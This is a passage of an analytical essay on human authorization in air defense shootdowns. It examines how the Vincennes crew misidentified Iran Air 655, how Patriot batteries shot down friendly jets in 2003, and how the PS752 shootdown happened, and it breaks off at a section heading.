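# Human authorization in air defense shootdowns: Iran Air 655, the 2003 Patriot fratricides and Flight PS752

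## What is a person asked to approve when an air defense system fires?

An air defense system uses radar, computers and missiles or guns to find and shoot down aircraft and missiles. At least 89 militaries use such systems (Bode and Watts, *Meaning-less Human Control*, 2021). Engineers have automated much of the work because an attacker may be only minutes or seconds away, but armed forces usually keep some part of the decision to fire for a person. Human authorization here means a person's decision that the rules or the system's settings require before the weapon may fire. In 1988, 2003 and 2020, crews shot down two airliners and two friendly jets even though a person had a part in the decision to fire.

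On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian small boats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled trip from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The ship carried Aegis, the U.S. Navy's system for radar tracking and weapons control. Crew members had told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) established that Rogers decided to fire and turned the firing key.

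During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the U.S. Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in what soldiers call fratricide. The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died. The Patriot's software had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defense. The second was a U.S. Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died. An officer had ordered launchers brought to readiness, intending only to prepare, and the order set off a launch. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes both incidents in *Patriot Wars*.

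On 8 January 2020, Iran had fired missiles at American positions in Iraq and was expecting retaliation. An operator in Iran's Revolutionary Guard launched two missiles from a Tor-M1, a mobile short-range system, at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 as it climbed away from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), the operator judged the aircraft a threat, tried to report it to a coordination center, and fired when no answer came, which procedure forbade. Iran had an interest in blaming one operator. However, although the investigators for the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) were scathing about Iran's account in general, they knew of nothing that contradicted this part of it.

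### From radar contact to launch

The U.S. Army's field manual (2020) divides air and missile defense into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. To engage is to fire a weapon at a particular target. The "track and identify" step includes two judgments that are easy to confuse. Classification means judging what kind of object the radar has found, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Identification means judging whether it is friendly or hostile.

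The Vincennes's computers recorded the steps of the engagement and their times. The first steps were almost entirely automatic. At about 10:17 a.m. Iranian time, the radar detected an aircraft 47 nautical miles away. The computer opened a track, a running record of one detected object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. The track was soon numbered 4131.

Operators then began adding to the record. One labeled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as the aircraft crossed the coast. Another checked a timetable of commercial flights, queried the aircraft's transponder and announced a possible F-14. Two minutes after detection, the crew started radio warnings, first on the military distress frequency and then on the civil one. At four minutes, with the aircraft 28 miles off, the crew told the regional task force commander that they intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away.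 The commander, an admiral aboard a ship in Bahrain, agreed but said to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he based his approval on a description he could not check.

Rogers let the 20-mile mark pass and decided to fire more than a minute later. The launch still required several human actions. The missile system supervisor asked for confirmation of the order, received it and pressed a button marked "firing authorize", and Rogers turned a key. A missile struck the airliner eight miles from the ship, a little over seven minutes after the radar first picked up the plane.

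Aegis supplied the measurements, and the recorded ones were accurate, but it did not identify the aircraft as an F-14. Identifying the type of aircraft was the crew's job. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do this.

The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) assigns the Patriot to every type of airborne threat from very low to high altitude, so the same battery may face aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. In Hawley's chart of the Patriot decision cycle, the machine detects and classifies an object. Humans then use outside information and context to decide whose it is and whether the rules allow them to shoot it. A Patriot operator who approves a shot is therefore endorsing a classification made by software, whereas Rogers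 was endorsing one made by his own sailors. The Tor-M1 operator near Tehran classified the track himself and decided on his own to fire.

A person therefore approves a claim about a track. Rogers never saw the Airbus. He had a symbol on a screen and reports about it, and his approval could be no more reliable than those reports unless he had the time and means to test them.

### What a transponder reply can settle

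One of the few tests available is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The codes come in several modes, of which I, II and IV are for military aircraft. The glossary in the U.S. Department of Defense investigation lists Mode III as civilian, but the investigators added that all aircraft can send it, including military ones. A Mode II reply is therefore evidence that an aircraft is military, but a Mode III reply does little to show whether it is military or civilian. Iranian military aircraft had used Modes I, II and III over the Gulf and had sometimes flown along the commercial air routes. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code, 6760, from takeoff until the missile hit.

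A missing reply is even weaker evidence of what an aircraft is. *FM 44-46*, a U.S. Army field manual, explains the tones that a missile gunner hears after sending a query. Two beeps mean a positive friend, answering in Mode IV; one beep means a possible friend, answering in Mode III; many beeps mean an unknown aircraft; and no beep means a malfunction. None of these results means "enemy". A friendly pilot's transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and an airliner has no equipment for answering a military query.

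A missing IFF reply does not show that an aircraft is harmless either. In April 1988, less than three months before the Vincennes fired, Iranian F-4 fighters threatened American ships and sent no IFF reply in any mode all day. So a correct reply from the right aircraft can be good grounds for holding fire, but IFF alone cannot justify shooting. A crew whose IFF result is "unknown" has to rely on the aircraft's course, speed and height, radio calls, and the rules it is operating under.

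### Settings and rules

The Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator orders it to, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator's role in automatic mode is supervisory control, which means watching an automated process and stepping in when it errs. An operator who does nothing, whether distracted, confused or unsure, therefore delays a launch in semi-automatic mode but permits one in automatic mode.

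The reason to use automatic mode is ballistic missile defense. Hawley argues that the steps of such an engagement are too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each one, and a defense that waits for a person may not fire in time. But the Patriot inherited its automatic logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the tracks are more ambiguous. Hawley's main complaint is that its automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement short of halting it.

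Standby is a physical barrier in addition to the mode switch, because a Patriot launcher on standby will not fire even if the system is in automatic mode. After the Tornado was lost, commanders used standby to give themselves a second look before any launch. An order changing a launcher's status can therefore release a missile without anyone saying "fire", as happened when the F/A-18 was shot down.

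Rules of engagement are orders, separate from any of these settings, that specify when and on whose authority a unit may fire. They may leave the decision with the crew or reserve it to a higher command. The Army's 2020 manual describes a "kill chain" of commanders who can authorize engagements, and calls for delegating that authority to the lowest level possible. Rules of engagement have often left self-defense to the unit under attack. Rogers's first duty under his rules was to defend his ship, and the Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado was also allowed to fire in self-defense.

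Reserving approval to a higher headquarters makes sense when its staff have information the crew lacks, as they did in Tehran. The coordination center had cleared PS752 to depart, and Janes (2020), the defense publisher, noted that it might have spotted the operator's mistake if his message had got through. But seeking approval takes time and requires a working radio link, and a ballistic missile can arrive before headquarters answers.

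A rule also stops nothing physically. The Tor-M1 operator was forbidden to fire without a command, and the missile left the launcher anyway.

### Three meanings of "a human in the loop"

People who say that a weapon has "a human in the loop" may mean that a rule requires someone's approval before it fires, that the equipment cannot fire until an operator does something, or that a person has examined the target and could refuse. The shootdowns largely show that one of these conditions can be met without the others.

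When Flight PS752 was shot down over Tehran, a rule required approval to fire, but nobody with the authority to approve the shot did so. The equipment waited for a human to act, but the man who acted was the one the rule was meant to restrain. In the F/A-18 case, the launchers would have stayed on standby without a human order, but the officer who gave it did not mean to approve a shot. He either did not know, or did not remember in the moment, that the batteries under him would fire as soon as a launcher was ready.

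The Vincennes comes closest to having a human in the loop in every sense. Rogers had the authority to fire, the launch required his key, and he had considered the aircraft a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding. He could have refused, and he had already held fire once, when the aircraft was 20 miles away. But he was also directing the fight against the boats, and some of the important information his crew gave him about the aircraft was false.

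These distinctions matter to the dispute over autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on. States have been debating these weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and many proposals would legally require "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Participants in that debate have tended to treat air defense as unproblematic because they assume its operators already have such control, an assumption Bode and Watts reject because they think automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision. Their version of "examined the target and could refuse" is demanding, since a person exercises real control only if they understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and can question what the machine proposes.

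Hawley, who spent a career inside the system that Bode and Watts criticize from outside, is hardly more reassuring. American policy has long required "positive human control" of such weapons without clearly defining it, and Hawley reports that officials have accepted little more than "a warm body" at the control station as meeting the requirement. But Hawley does not want a person to approve every shot, because operators who insisted on doing so during a large ballistic missile salvo could be overwhelmed and fail to protect the people they were defending.

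Whether human authorization is worth its drawbacks depends on its protective value, which is how much it reduces the chance of firing on the wrong target. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system acting alone would mistakenly fire on 100 friendly or civilian aircraft. If operators refuse 90 of those shots, authorization removes 90% of the danger. If they approve all 100, it removes none, even though a person approved every launch. A rule or a firing key can ensure only that someone is asked, and in Tehran the rule failed to do even that. Protection depends on how often the person asked would refuse to fire on a wrong target. This is hard to measure because refusals leave no wreckage to investigate.

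## Why did the captain of the USS Vincennes approve firing on an airliner?

Captain Will Rogers approved the shot because he believed that an Iranian F-14 was diving toward his ship and ignoring warnings to turn away. Nobody had answered the warnings, but the aircraft was an Airbus airliner, and it climbed steadily from takeoff until the first missile hit it.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, could be sure of the climb because the ship's computers had recorded the radar data and most of the buttons operators pressed. However, the tapes contain nothing from the consoles of Rogers or his air warfare officer, so nobody can check what either man had on his screen. Nobody recorded the crew's internal voice circuit either, as Dotterway (1992) noted in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate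 School. Investigators had to piece together what the crew said from memories, some of which were demonstrably wrong.

Vincennes had been firing at the Iranian boats for about four minutes when the Airbus took off. Three minutes later a live round jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep its other gun pointed at the boats. The turn knocked books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information center, the dark room where Rogers and his officers were directing the fight.

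The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and commanders had since told captains in the Gulf that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. US intelligence had warned of Iranian action around the Fourth of July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown during the last big surface battle, in April.

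In the table below, the distances and heights come from the ship's tapes, and the events come from Fogarty's reconstruction.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Height (feet) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | just after takeoff | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | An operator checks the airline timetable |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | First radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator announces a possible F-14 |
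| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The task force commander agrees to the plan to fire |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 14 | 12,000 | Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

### How the Airbus became an F-14

The F-14 report came from a transponder query set to the wrong location. The identification supervisor, a sailor who queried aircraft transponders, had a unit that read identification friend or foe (IFF) replies from a chosen span of distance, called the range gate. The gate did not follow a moving aircraft, so after selecting a track, the supervisor had to move the gate by hand as the aircraft flew on.

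According to U.S. Department of Defense investigators, the supervisor selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved toward the ship, but the gate stayed over the airfield. If a military aircraft on the ground there answered his query, the answer would appear on his unit as though the selected track had sent it. A layer of air near the sea surface made this more likely by bending radio waves along the surface and extending their range.

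He saw a Mode II reply with code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 to all stations on the internal voice circuit, and another operator added the label "F-14" to the track on the large screens in front of Rogers. Nobody identified the aircraft that sent the reply, so this account is a reconstruction, though a good one. The ship's main computer, which matched replies to tracks, never attached a Mode II reply to the Airbus.

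Crew members did make some checks. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the officers, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. This should have weakened the theory that it was an F-14, but could not rule it out, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. The identification supervisor had already checked the airline timetable, which listed Flight 655 for 9:50. Dotterway writes that the supervisor ruled out the flight because it took off 27 minutes late. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history command, also blames the darkness of the room and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai in the short history *The Fog of War*.

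At 10:21 one officer saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. According to Admiral Crowe, nobody else in the room challenged the identification of the aircraft as an F-14. The published timeline does not show anyone following up the officer's suggestion.

### The unanswered warnings

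Rogers counted the aircraft's silence as a reason to fire. Vincennes sent most of its warnings on the military distress frequency, where its operator addressed an "Iranian fighter" and later an "Iranian F-14". The airliner's crew would have been more likely to hear a warning on the civil distress frequency, 121.5 megahertz, which Iran Air had told its pilots to monitor at all times over the Gulf. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, found that American ships sent four warnings on that frequency, three from Vincennes and one from the frigate USS Sides (UPI, 1988). ICAO thought the pilots might not have been listening so early in the flight, or might not have realized that the ships were addressing them.

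The second possibility is plausible. Vincennes's operators described the aircraft by its course, speed, and height or position, in a region that more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed every week. Only the warning from Sides, issued 40 seconds before the launch, included the transponder code that the Airbus was sending. David Evans's *Vincennes Case Study* (US Naval Institute, 1993) cites a Navy report to ICAO, which concluded that this was the only warning a pilot could not have taken as meant for someone else.

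According to the U.S. Department of Defense record, Fogarty thought the pilot did not respond to the American warnings because he was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. Fogarty also called the warnings ambiguous, but Crowe called the pilot's failure to listen and respond "significantly negligent".

American crews in the Gulf also had little experience of challenging airliners. In the month before the shootdown, their ships issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial ones. On 8 June, a British Airways pilot had obeyed a warship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. An airliner's crew might therefore have failed to hear or recognize a warning, or hesitated to obey it, so Flight 655's silence was poor evidence of an attack.

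### The admiral's approval

Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander in Bahrain, was farther from the gunfight than Rogers but had less information because he had no live data link. U.S. Department of Defense investigators found that his staff had airline schedules in another office but had not plotted them in the room where he was following events.

Admiral Less agreed because Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14 and said it was inbound. Fogarty added that Less trusted Rogers and the Aegis system. The warning Less asked for added little because the crew was already sending warnings.

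Two people formally approved the engagement, but both relied on the same stray IFF reply. This was a shared error, in which one false piece of information misleads everyone who relies on it. Less's approval could have protected the airliner only if he had known something that Rogers did not, or had had time to ask how the crew had identified the aircraft as an F-14.

### The false report of a descent

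When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers's air warfare officer wanted to fire, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected none of the radar signals an F-14 might emit. His crew then tried to point a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, which a fighter's warning equipment would detect but an airliner would normally not notice. Dotterway reports that an operator's procedural error delayed the attempt until the moment of firing.

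As the aircraft came closer, Rogers heard reports, mainly from the tactical information coordinator, that it was descending. Until it was about 15 miles away, the ranges and heights he received matched the tapes. After that the coordinator reported a descent, although his own console would have shown a climb. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command and reviewed the investigation, said the coordinator broke into the voice circuit at every opportunity because he feared that the officers were forgetting about the aircraft. By the end the coordinator was reportedly yelling. Crowe estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the coordinator's first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

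U.S. Department of Defense investigators never fully explained why the coordinator was heard reporting a falling altitude. They suggested that he might have called out only distances, which his listeners took for altitudes, or that he had confused the two figures on his readout. The Airbus was at 12,370 feet when it was 12 miles away, so a countdown of miles could be mistaken for a countdown of thousands of feet.

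The better-known explanation is "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced that he knows what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty had asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist because the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that the coordinator had become convinced he was watching an F-14 and then distorted the data to match an attack. This explanation fits the facts and does not require anyone to have lied. However, the two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty wrote only that the coordinator "appears" to have distorted the data.

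Other sailors also remembered a descent, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached that belief independently. Several remembered an altitude of around 7,800 feet, and Fogarty traced one such memory to a reading from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the Airbus was falling into the sea.

The air warfare officer, who sat beside Rogers, could have corrected the report by checking the console in front of him, which could display the aircraft's height. Instead he passed the report on as fact. He told the investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them," meaning the operators, whom he had worked with and considered reliable.

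For the Gulf deployment, Rogers had moved his most trusted air warfare officer into the seat next to him. That officer was overloaded because he had to report both the air and the surface battle to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer took over supervising the air-defense operators. Crist thought this change had removed a double check. Fogarty believed that a coordinator under the new supervisor had taken on a leading role because he saw the supervisor as weak.

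Rogers could not have caught the error on the large screens, because they could not show height in real time. They showed each track's position, course, speed and label, including the false label "F-14" for the airliner. To see height, someone had to select the track and read the figures on a smaller console display. Rogers did not usually use his, because he thought his operators read it better than he did, and he had his own display set to the boats. Fogarty and Crowe both wanted the Navy to consider adding height to the large screens.

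### Did someone read out the wrong aircraft's height?

Rogers later offered another explanation, which Dotterway described after interviewing him. Rogers said an operator had given him a correct report about a different plane.

Vincennes first assigned the Airbus track number 4474. Sides, which exchanged radar data with Vincennes over a network called Link 11, assigned the same aircraft 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators. The destroyer USS Spruance then happened to assign 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship passed that track to Vincennes. When the Airbus was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in that number and reported an aircraft descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

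The tapes support part of this story. At 10:22 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. That track was an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two of the Vincennes's sailors later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, but the Airbus's highest recorded speed was about 385 knots.

In Dotterway's statistical analysis, the recorded heights and distances of the Airbus have a correlation of −0.997, which means that height rose almost in a straight line as distance shrank. Adding the 4474 reading weakens the correlation to −0.293. This confirms that track 4474 was another aircraft by then, but it cannot show that anyone told Rogers about that aircraft's descent.

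Fogarty had concluded that a track crossover on Link 11 "did not occur", which contradicts Rogers's explanation. Fogarty's stated reason was that no two aircraft had shared track number 4131 during the engagement. But Rogers's explanation depends on the reuse of track number 4474, which the published finding does not cover.

Evans raises a different objection in the US Naval Institute article: Rogers announced his intention to fire before the aircraft reached 20 miles, so a mix-up at 20 miles could not have caused the announcement. That is right, but Rogers then held fire, and a mix-up could still have influenced his final decision.

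The coordinator also remembered reporting a descent when the aircraft was 11 miles away and closer, which is a bigger problem for the reused-number explanation. A five-second look at the wrong track, well before that, might have started the belief that the aircraft was diving, but it could not have produced the later reports. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article from the Naval Postgraduate School, calls the reused number "one possible explanation". Cox presents it as established fact, which is more than the evidence supports.

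### Would accurate reports have changed the decision?

Crist and Crowe agreed that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew. Crist thought the last false report, of a rapid descent toward the ship, "may have been pivotal", but Crowe thought neither error had been critical.

Crowe argued that even with accurate reports, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft that he had to treat as hostile. Without the F-14 report, the track would have kept its original label of "unknown, assumed enemy". An attacker could disguise itself by sending a civilian transponder code and flying along an airway, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. In Crowe's view, Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft until someone proved it harmless, and "the proof never came".

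Rogers had other grounds for suspicion, but they could also fit an ordinary flight to Dubai. The aircraft had left an airfield that fighters used, it was flying straight at his ship, it had not replied, and it was three or four miles off the center of its airway. The airway was 20 miles wide, however, so the Airbus was well inside it. Vincennes had maneuvered to within a mile of the center line, so an airliner on its normal route would fly almost directly toward the ship.

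Crowe is more convincing about the IFF error than about the descent. Rogers already believed that the aircraft was an F-14 when it was 20 miles away, and he still held fire. By the time he gave the order, the aircraft was much closer and he had heard that it was diving, and nobody can now separate the effects of these two changes. Rogers testified that the descent was one piece of information among many, while the U.S. Department of Defense investigators described height as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. They also thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

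If accurate reports would not have changed Rogers's decision, as Crowe's defense of him implies, then human authorization gave this airliner almost no protection, however well the crew did its job.

### What the crew of the Sides concluded

A second American captain was watching the same aircraft and judged it harmless. Commander David Carlson of the Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, could see the aircraft's track through the data link and heard Vincennes identify it as an F-14. He told Evans for the US Naval Institute article that he saw no threat because the aircraft was climbing, slow and sending out no radar signals, and because there was no precedent for an F-14 attacking a ship. Investigators had recorded a similar assessment from him in 1988, before he became one of Rogers's public critics.

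Some of Carlson's sailors read a transponder code in the 6700 range and concluded that the aircraft was a "haj" flight, the crews' nickname for the regular Iran Air service. One of them recalled telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Cox writes that Carlson also assessed the aircraft as a civilian airliner. But by Carlson's own account, he still thought it was an F-14 that posed no danger, and he learned of his sailors' conclusion only after Rogers had fired.

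Carlson never shared his doubts with the crew of Vincennes. He was astonished when he heard Rogers announce the plan to shoot, but he reasoned that officers on an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard must have better information. He later said that he bore some responsibility for not pushing for a second look.

Carlson had an easier decision than Rogers, because the aircraft was going to pass his ship at a distance and he was not in a gunfight. His assessment still counts against Crowe's view that the errors made little difference. Carlson had heard the false F-14 report too, but he also knew the aircraft was climbing, and he gave that as one of his reasons for leaving it alone.

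### How Vincennes came to be there

Evans mainly objects that the investigators studied the pressure of the last few minutes without asking who had created it. Earlier that morning, Rogers had sent a helicopter to watch the Iranian boats. Its pilot had orders to stay at least four miles from them, and he admitted under oath that he had gone closer. When he reported that the boats had shot at him, Vincennes headed north at high speed. The ship entered Iranian territorial waters at about 10:10, according to the US Naval Institute article. Rogers received permission to fire on the boats a minute later, and they turned toward him only after that.

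The unclassified version of Fogarty's report left out the ship's crossing into Iranian waters. In 1992 Crowe conceded to a congressional committee that the ship's tapes proved the crossing, but he argued that Vincennes had a right of innocent passage, which allows ships to travel peacefully through another country's waters. Evans replied that a ship chasing gunboats was not simply passing through. Rogers denied ever entering Iranian waters and said he had gone north to bring the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles. Cox, writing for the Navy thirty years later, confirms the crossing and says it violated standing orders.

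The two governments took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. In its written case, Iran stressed that the airliner was in Iranian airspace, over Iranian waters. The United States described an unidentified aircraft that rapidly approached ships in combat and ignored repeated warnings.

Other officers had worried about Rogers before the shootdown. On 2 June, during his first patrol, he brought Vincennes close to an Iranian warship that was lawfully searching a merchant vessel. Robert Hattan, then captain of the Sides, protested that this could provoke the Iranians, and headquarters ordered Vincennes to back off. Carlson, who was aboard the Sides and about to succeed Hattan, published his criticism in 1989, arguing that Vincennes had been too aggressive in shooting down the airliner. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* covered his criticism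 and reported the ship's nickname, "Robo Cruiser".

Rogers's conduct toward the Airbus does not entirely fit this description. He let it come well inside the distance at which he had said he would shoot, while his air warfare officer urged him to fire. Fogarty took this delay as evidence that Rogers understood how serious the decision was.

But the criticism of his earlier choices does not depend on his temperament. He took a ship designed for long-range air defense into a close fight with small boats, near a working airport and almost under an airway. That left him little time to identify aircraft and gave him something more urgent to watch. The Iranian boat crews also contributed to this, since one of them had fired near his helicopter. Less had also approved the attack on the boats, and according to Cox, Less did not know then that Vincennes was in Iranian waters.

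## What did the Patriot crews authorize in Iraq in 2003?

In Iraq, the Patriot's own equipment produced the false identifications, whereas on the Vincennes a sailor had mistakenly identified an airliner as an F-14. The Patriot crews had to decide whether to believe the equipment. A lieutenant in Kuwait believed it and approved the shot that destroyed the British Tornado. Ten days later, an officer who had not yet decided to fire gave an order that led to the loss of the U.S. Navy F/A-18.

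The Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the short public summary of a classified report on its wartime performance by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense. Crews could also fire to protect themselves from anti-radiation missiles, but the system had no assigned role against aircraft. Under those orders, a Patriot crew had no reason to fire on an aircraft unless the system displayed it as a missile.

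### A jet that looked like a missile

Tornado ZG710 was one of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, just after it began its descent, a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The other Tornado landed safely.

The most complete official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The board worked alongside U.S. Army investigators and had the jet's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries.

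The Patriot's computer classified tracks partly by how they moved. A ballistic missile's arc looks nothing like an aircraft's level flight. But an anti-radiation missile descends toward the radar it is homing on, and a jet landing near a Patriot battery descends in a similar way, as Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018). The Patriot's programmers increased the risk of confusing the two by writing criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

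The computer also treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, and the Tornado did not reply. Anyone in the battery who then took the missing reply as confirmation of the computer's classification would have been counting the same evidence twice.

### Why the Tornado's IFF did not protect it

Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two military IFF modes, the encrypted Mode IV and the unencrypted Mode I. The Tornado's Mode IV worked when ground crew tested it before engine start. A British missile unit that routinely checked departing aircraft reported no fault either. But the Ministry of Defence found no firm evidence that the Tornado had responded to any IFF query during the mission.

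The most likely cause of the IFF failure was a loss of power that did not trigger a cockpit warning. To follow the procedure for returning without IFF, the airmen would have had to know that theirs was not working. The RAF board concluded that the navigator had not disabled it, deliberately or by accident, though Scharre leaves open the possibility that the airmen switched it off over Iraq and forgot to turn it back on.

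The Patriot battery also had an IFF problem, because nobody had loaded its Mode I codes. But the RAF board found that the battery's Mode IV equipment worked throughout, and that a Mode IV reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the classification and the shot. Scharre therefore goes too far in concluding from the missing codes that the battery could not have seen the Tornado's reply even if the transponder had been working. The Mode I codes were a backup that would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode I.

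### What the battery could not learn from others

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had to relay radio messages to battalion headquarters through a neighboring battery and had no access to the wider picture of the airspace. The RAF board thought that with this picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

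In Scharre's account, the officer in charge was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. Her unit had received older equipment than it had trained on, then joined an unfamiliar battalion whose newer equipment could not exchange data with the unit's own. A little over an hour before the Tornado was hit, an American sergeant threw a grenade into a command tent at a nearby base. The battery sent soldiers to guard its perimeter in case of further attacks, which left the lieutenant and two enlisted soldiers in the control trailer.

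When the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading straight for her crew, the lieutenant radioed other Patriot units to ask whether they could see it, and none could. This was a sensible check, but it was inconclusive because the other radars might have been in the wrong place to detect a missile. To know how much their answers should worry her, she would have needed to know how often the Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles. The night before, her crew had trusted the system and apparently destroyed a real ballistic missile.

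Sources disagree about how long the lieutenant had. The RAF board says about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's program for designing equipment around its soldiers, gives less than 10 seconds. Hawley led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the two shootdowns. The Cove, an Australian Army forum, gives three minutes from classification to destruction. These figures may measure different parts of the engagement. A minute fits best with the lieutenant having had time to radio other units and hear back.

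Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The RAF board believed that the computer would have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the lieutenant had reason to think that waiting could get her soldiers killed, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

### Did the lieutenant fire, or did the computer?

In a passage about the missing communications equipment, the Ministry of Defence used the word "autonomously" to describe a battery working apart from its battalion, not its firing mode. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery "was operating in autonomous mode", which sounds as though the computer fired by itself.

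There are better reasons to suspect automatic fire. The Defense Science Board called the Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". According to Scharre, the Army ordered batteries to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles only after the Tornado was lost, so some may have been using automatic mode before then.

Neither the Ministry of Defence nor the Defense Science Board states which mode this battery was in, but official accounts agree that the crew fired. The British summary says they "launched the missile". U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that they fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board's point about waiting is further evidence that the crew fired, because a crew's delay can save an aircraft only in semi-automatic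 mode.

The Tornado shootdown was most likely a case of real human authorization. The lieutenant knew that she was approving a launch, had at least some time to think, and could have refused. She believed she was authorizing the destruction of a missile aimed at her own battery.

Central Command found no negligence and said that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. But Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to stop the system from treating a friendly aircraft without working IFF as an anti-radiation missile (Caplin, 2004). In effect, the rules required the lieutenant to confirm that the track met the criteria the computer had already applied, so a crew could follow them perfectly and still shoot down a friendly jet.

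### An F-16 fires on a Patriot

The next day, 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a U.S. Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* described the battery as preparing to launch and credited the pilot with averting disaster by firing first. This may be right, but a radar lock does not prove that anyone had decided to shoot. Benjamin Lambeth, a historian of air power quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, reported that Patriots had locked on to several other allied aircraft, whose crews had to maneuver hard, drop chaff to confuse the radar and call radar planes for help in breaking the lock. These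 encounters alone do not show whether a Patriot operator had considered firing and decided against it.

According to the Defense Science Board, the F-16 pilot had also misjudged a target, believing that the Patriot was an enemy missile site.

### The order to bring launchers to ready

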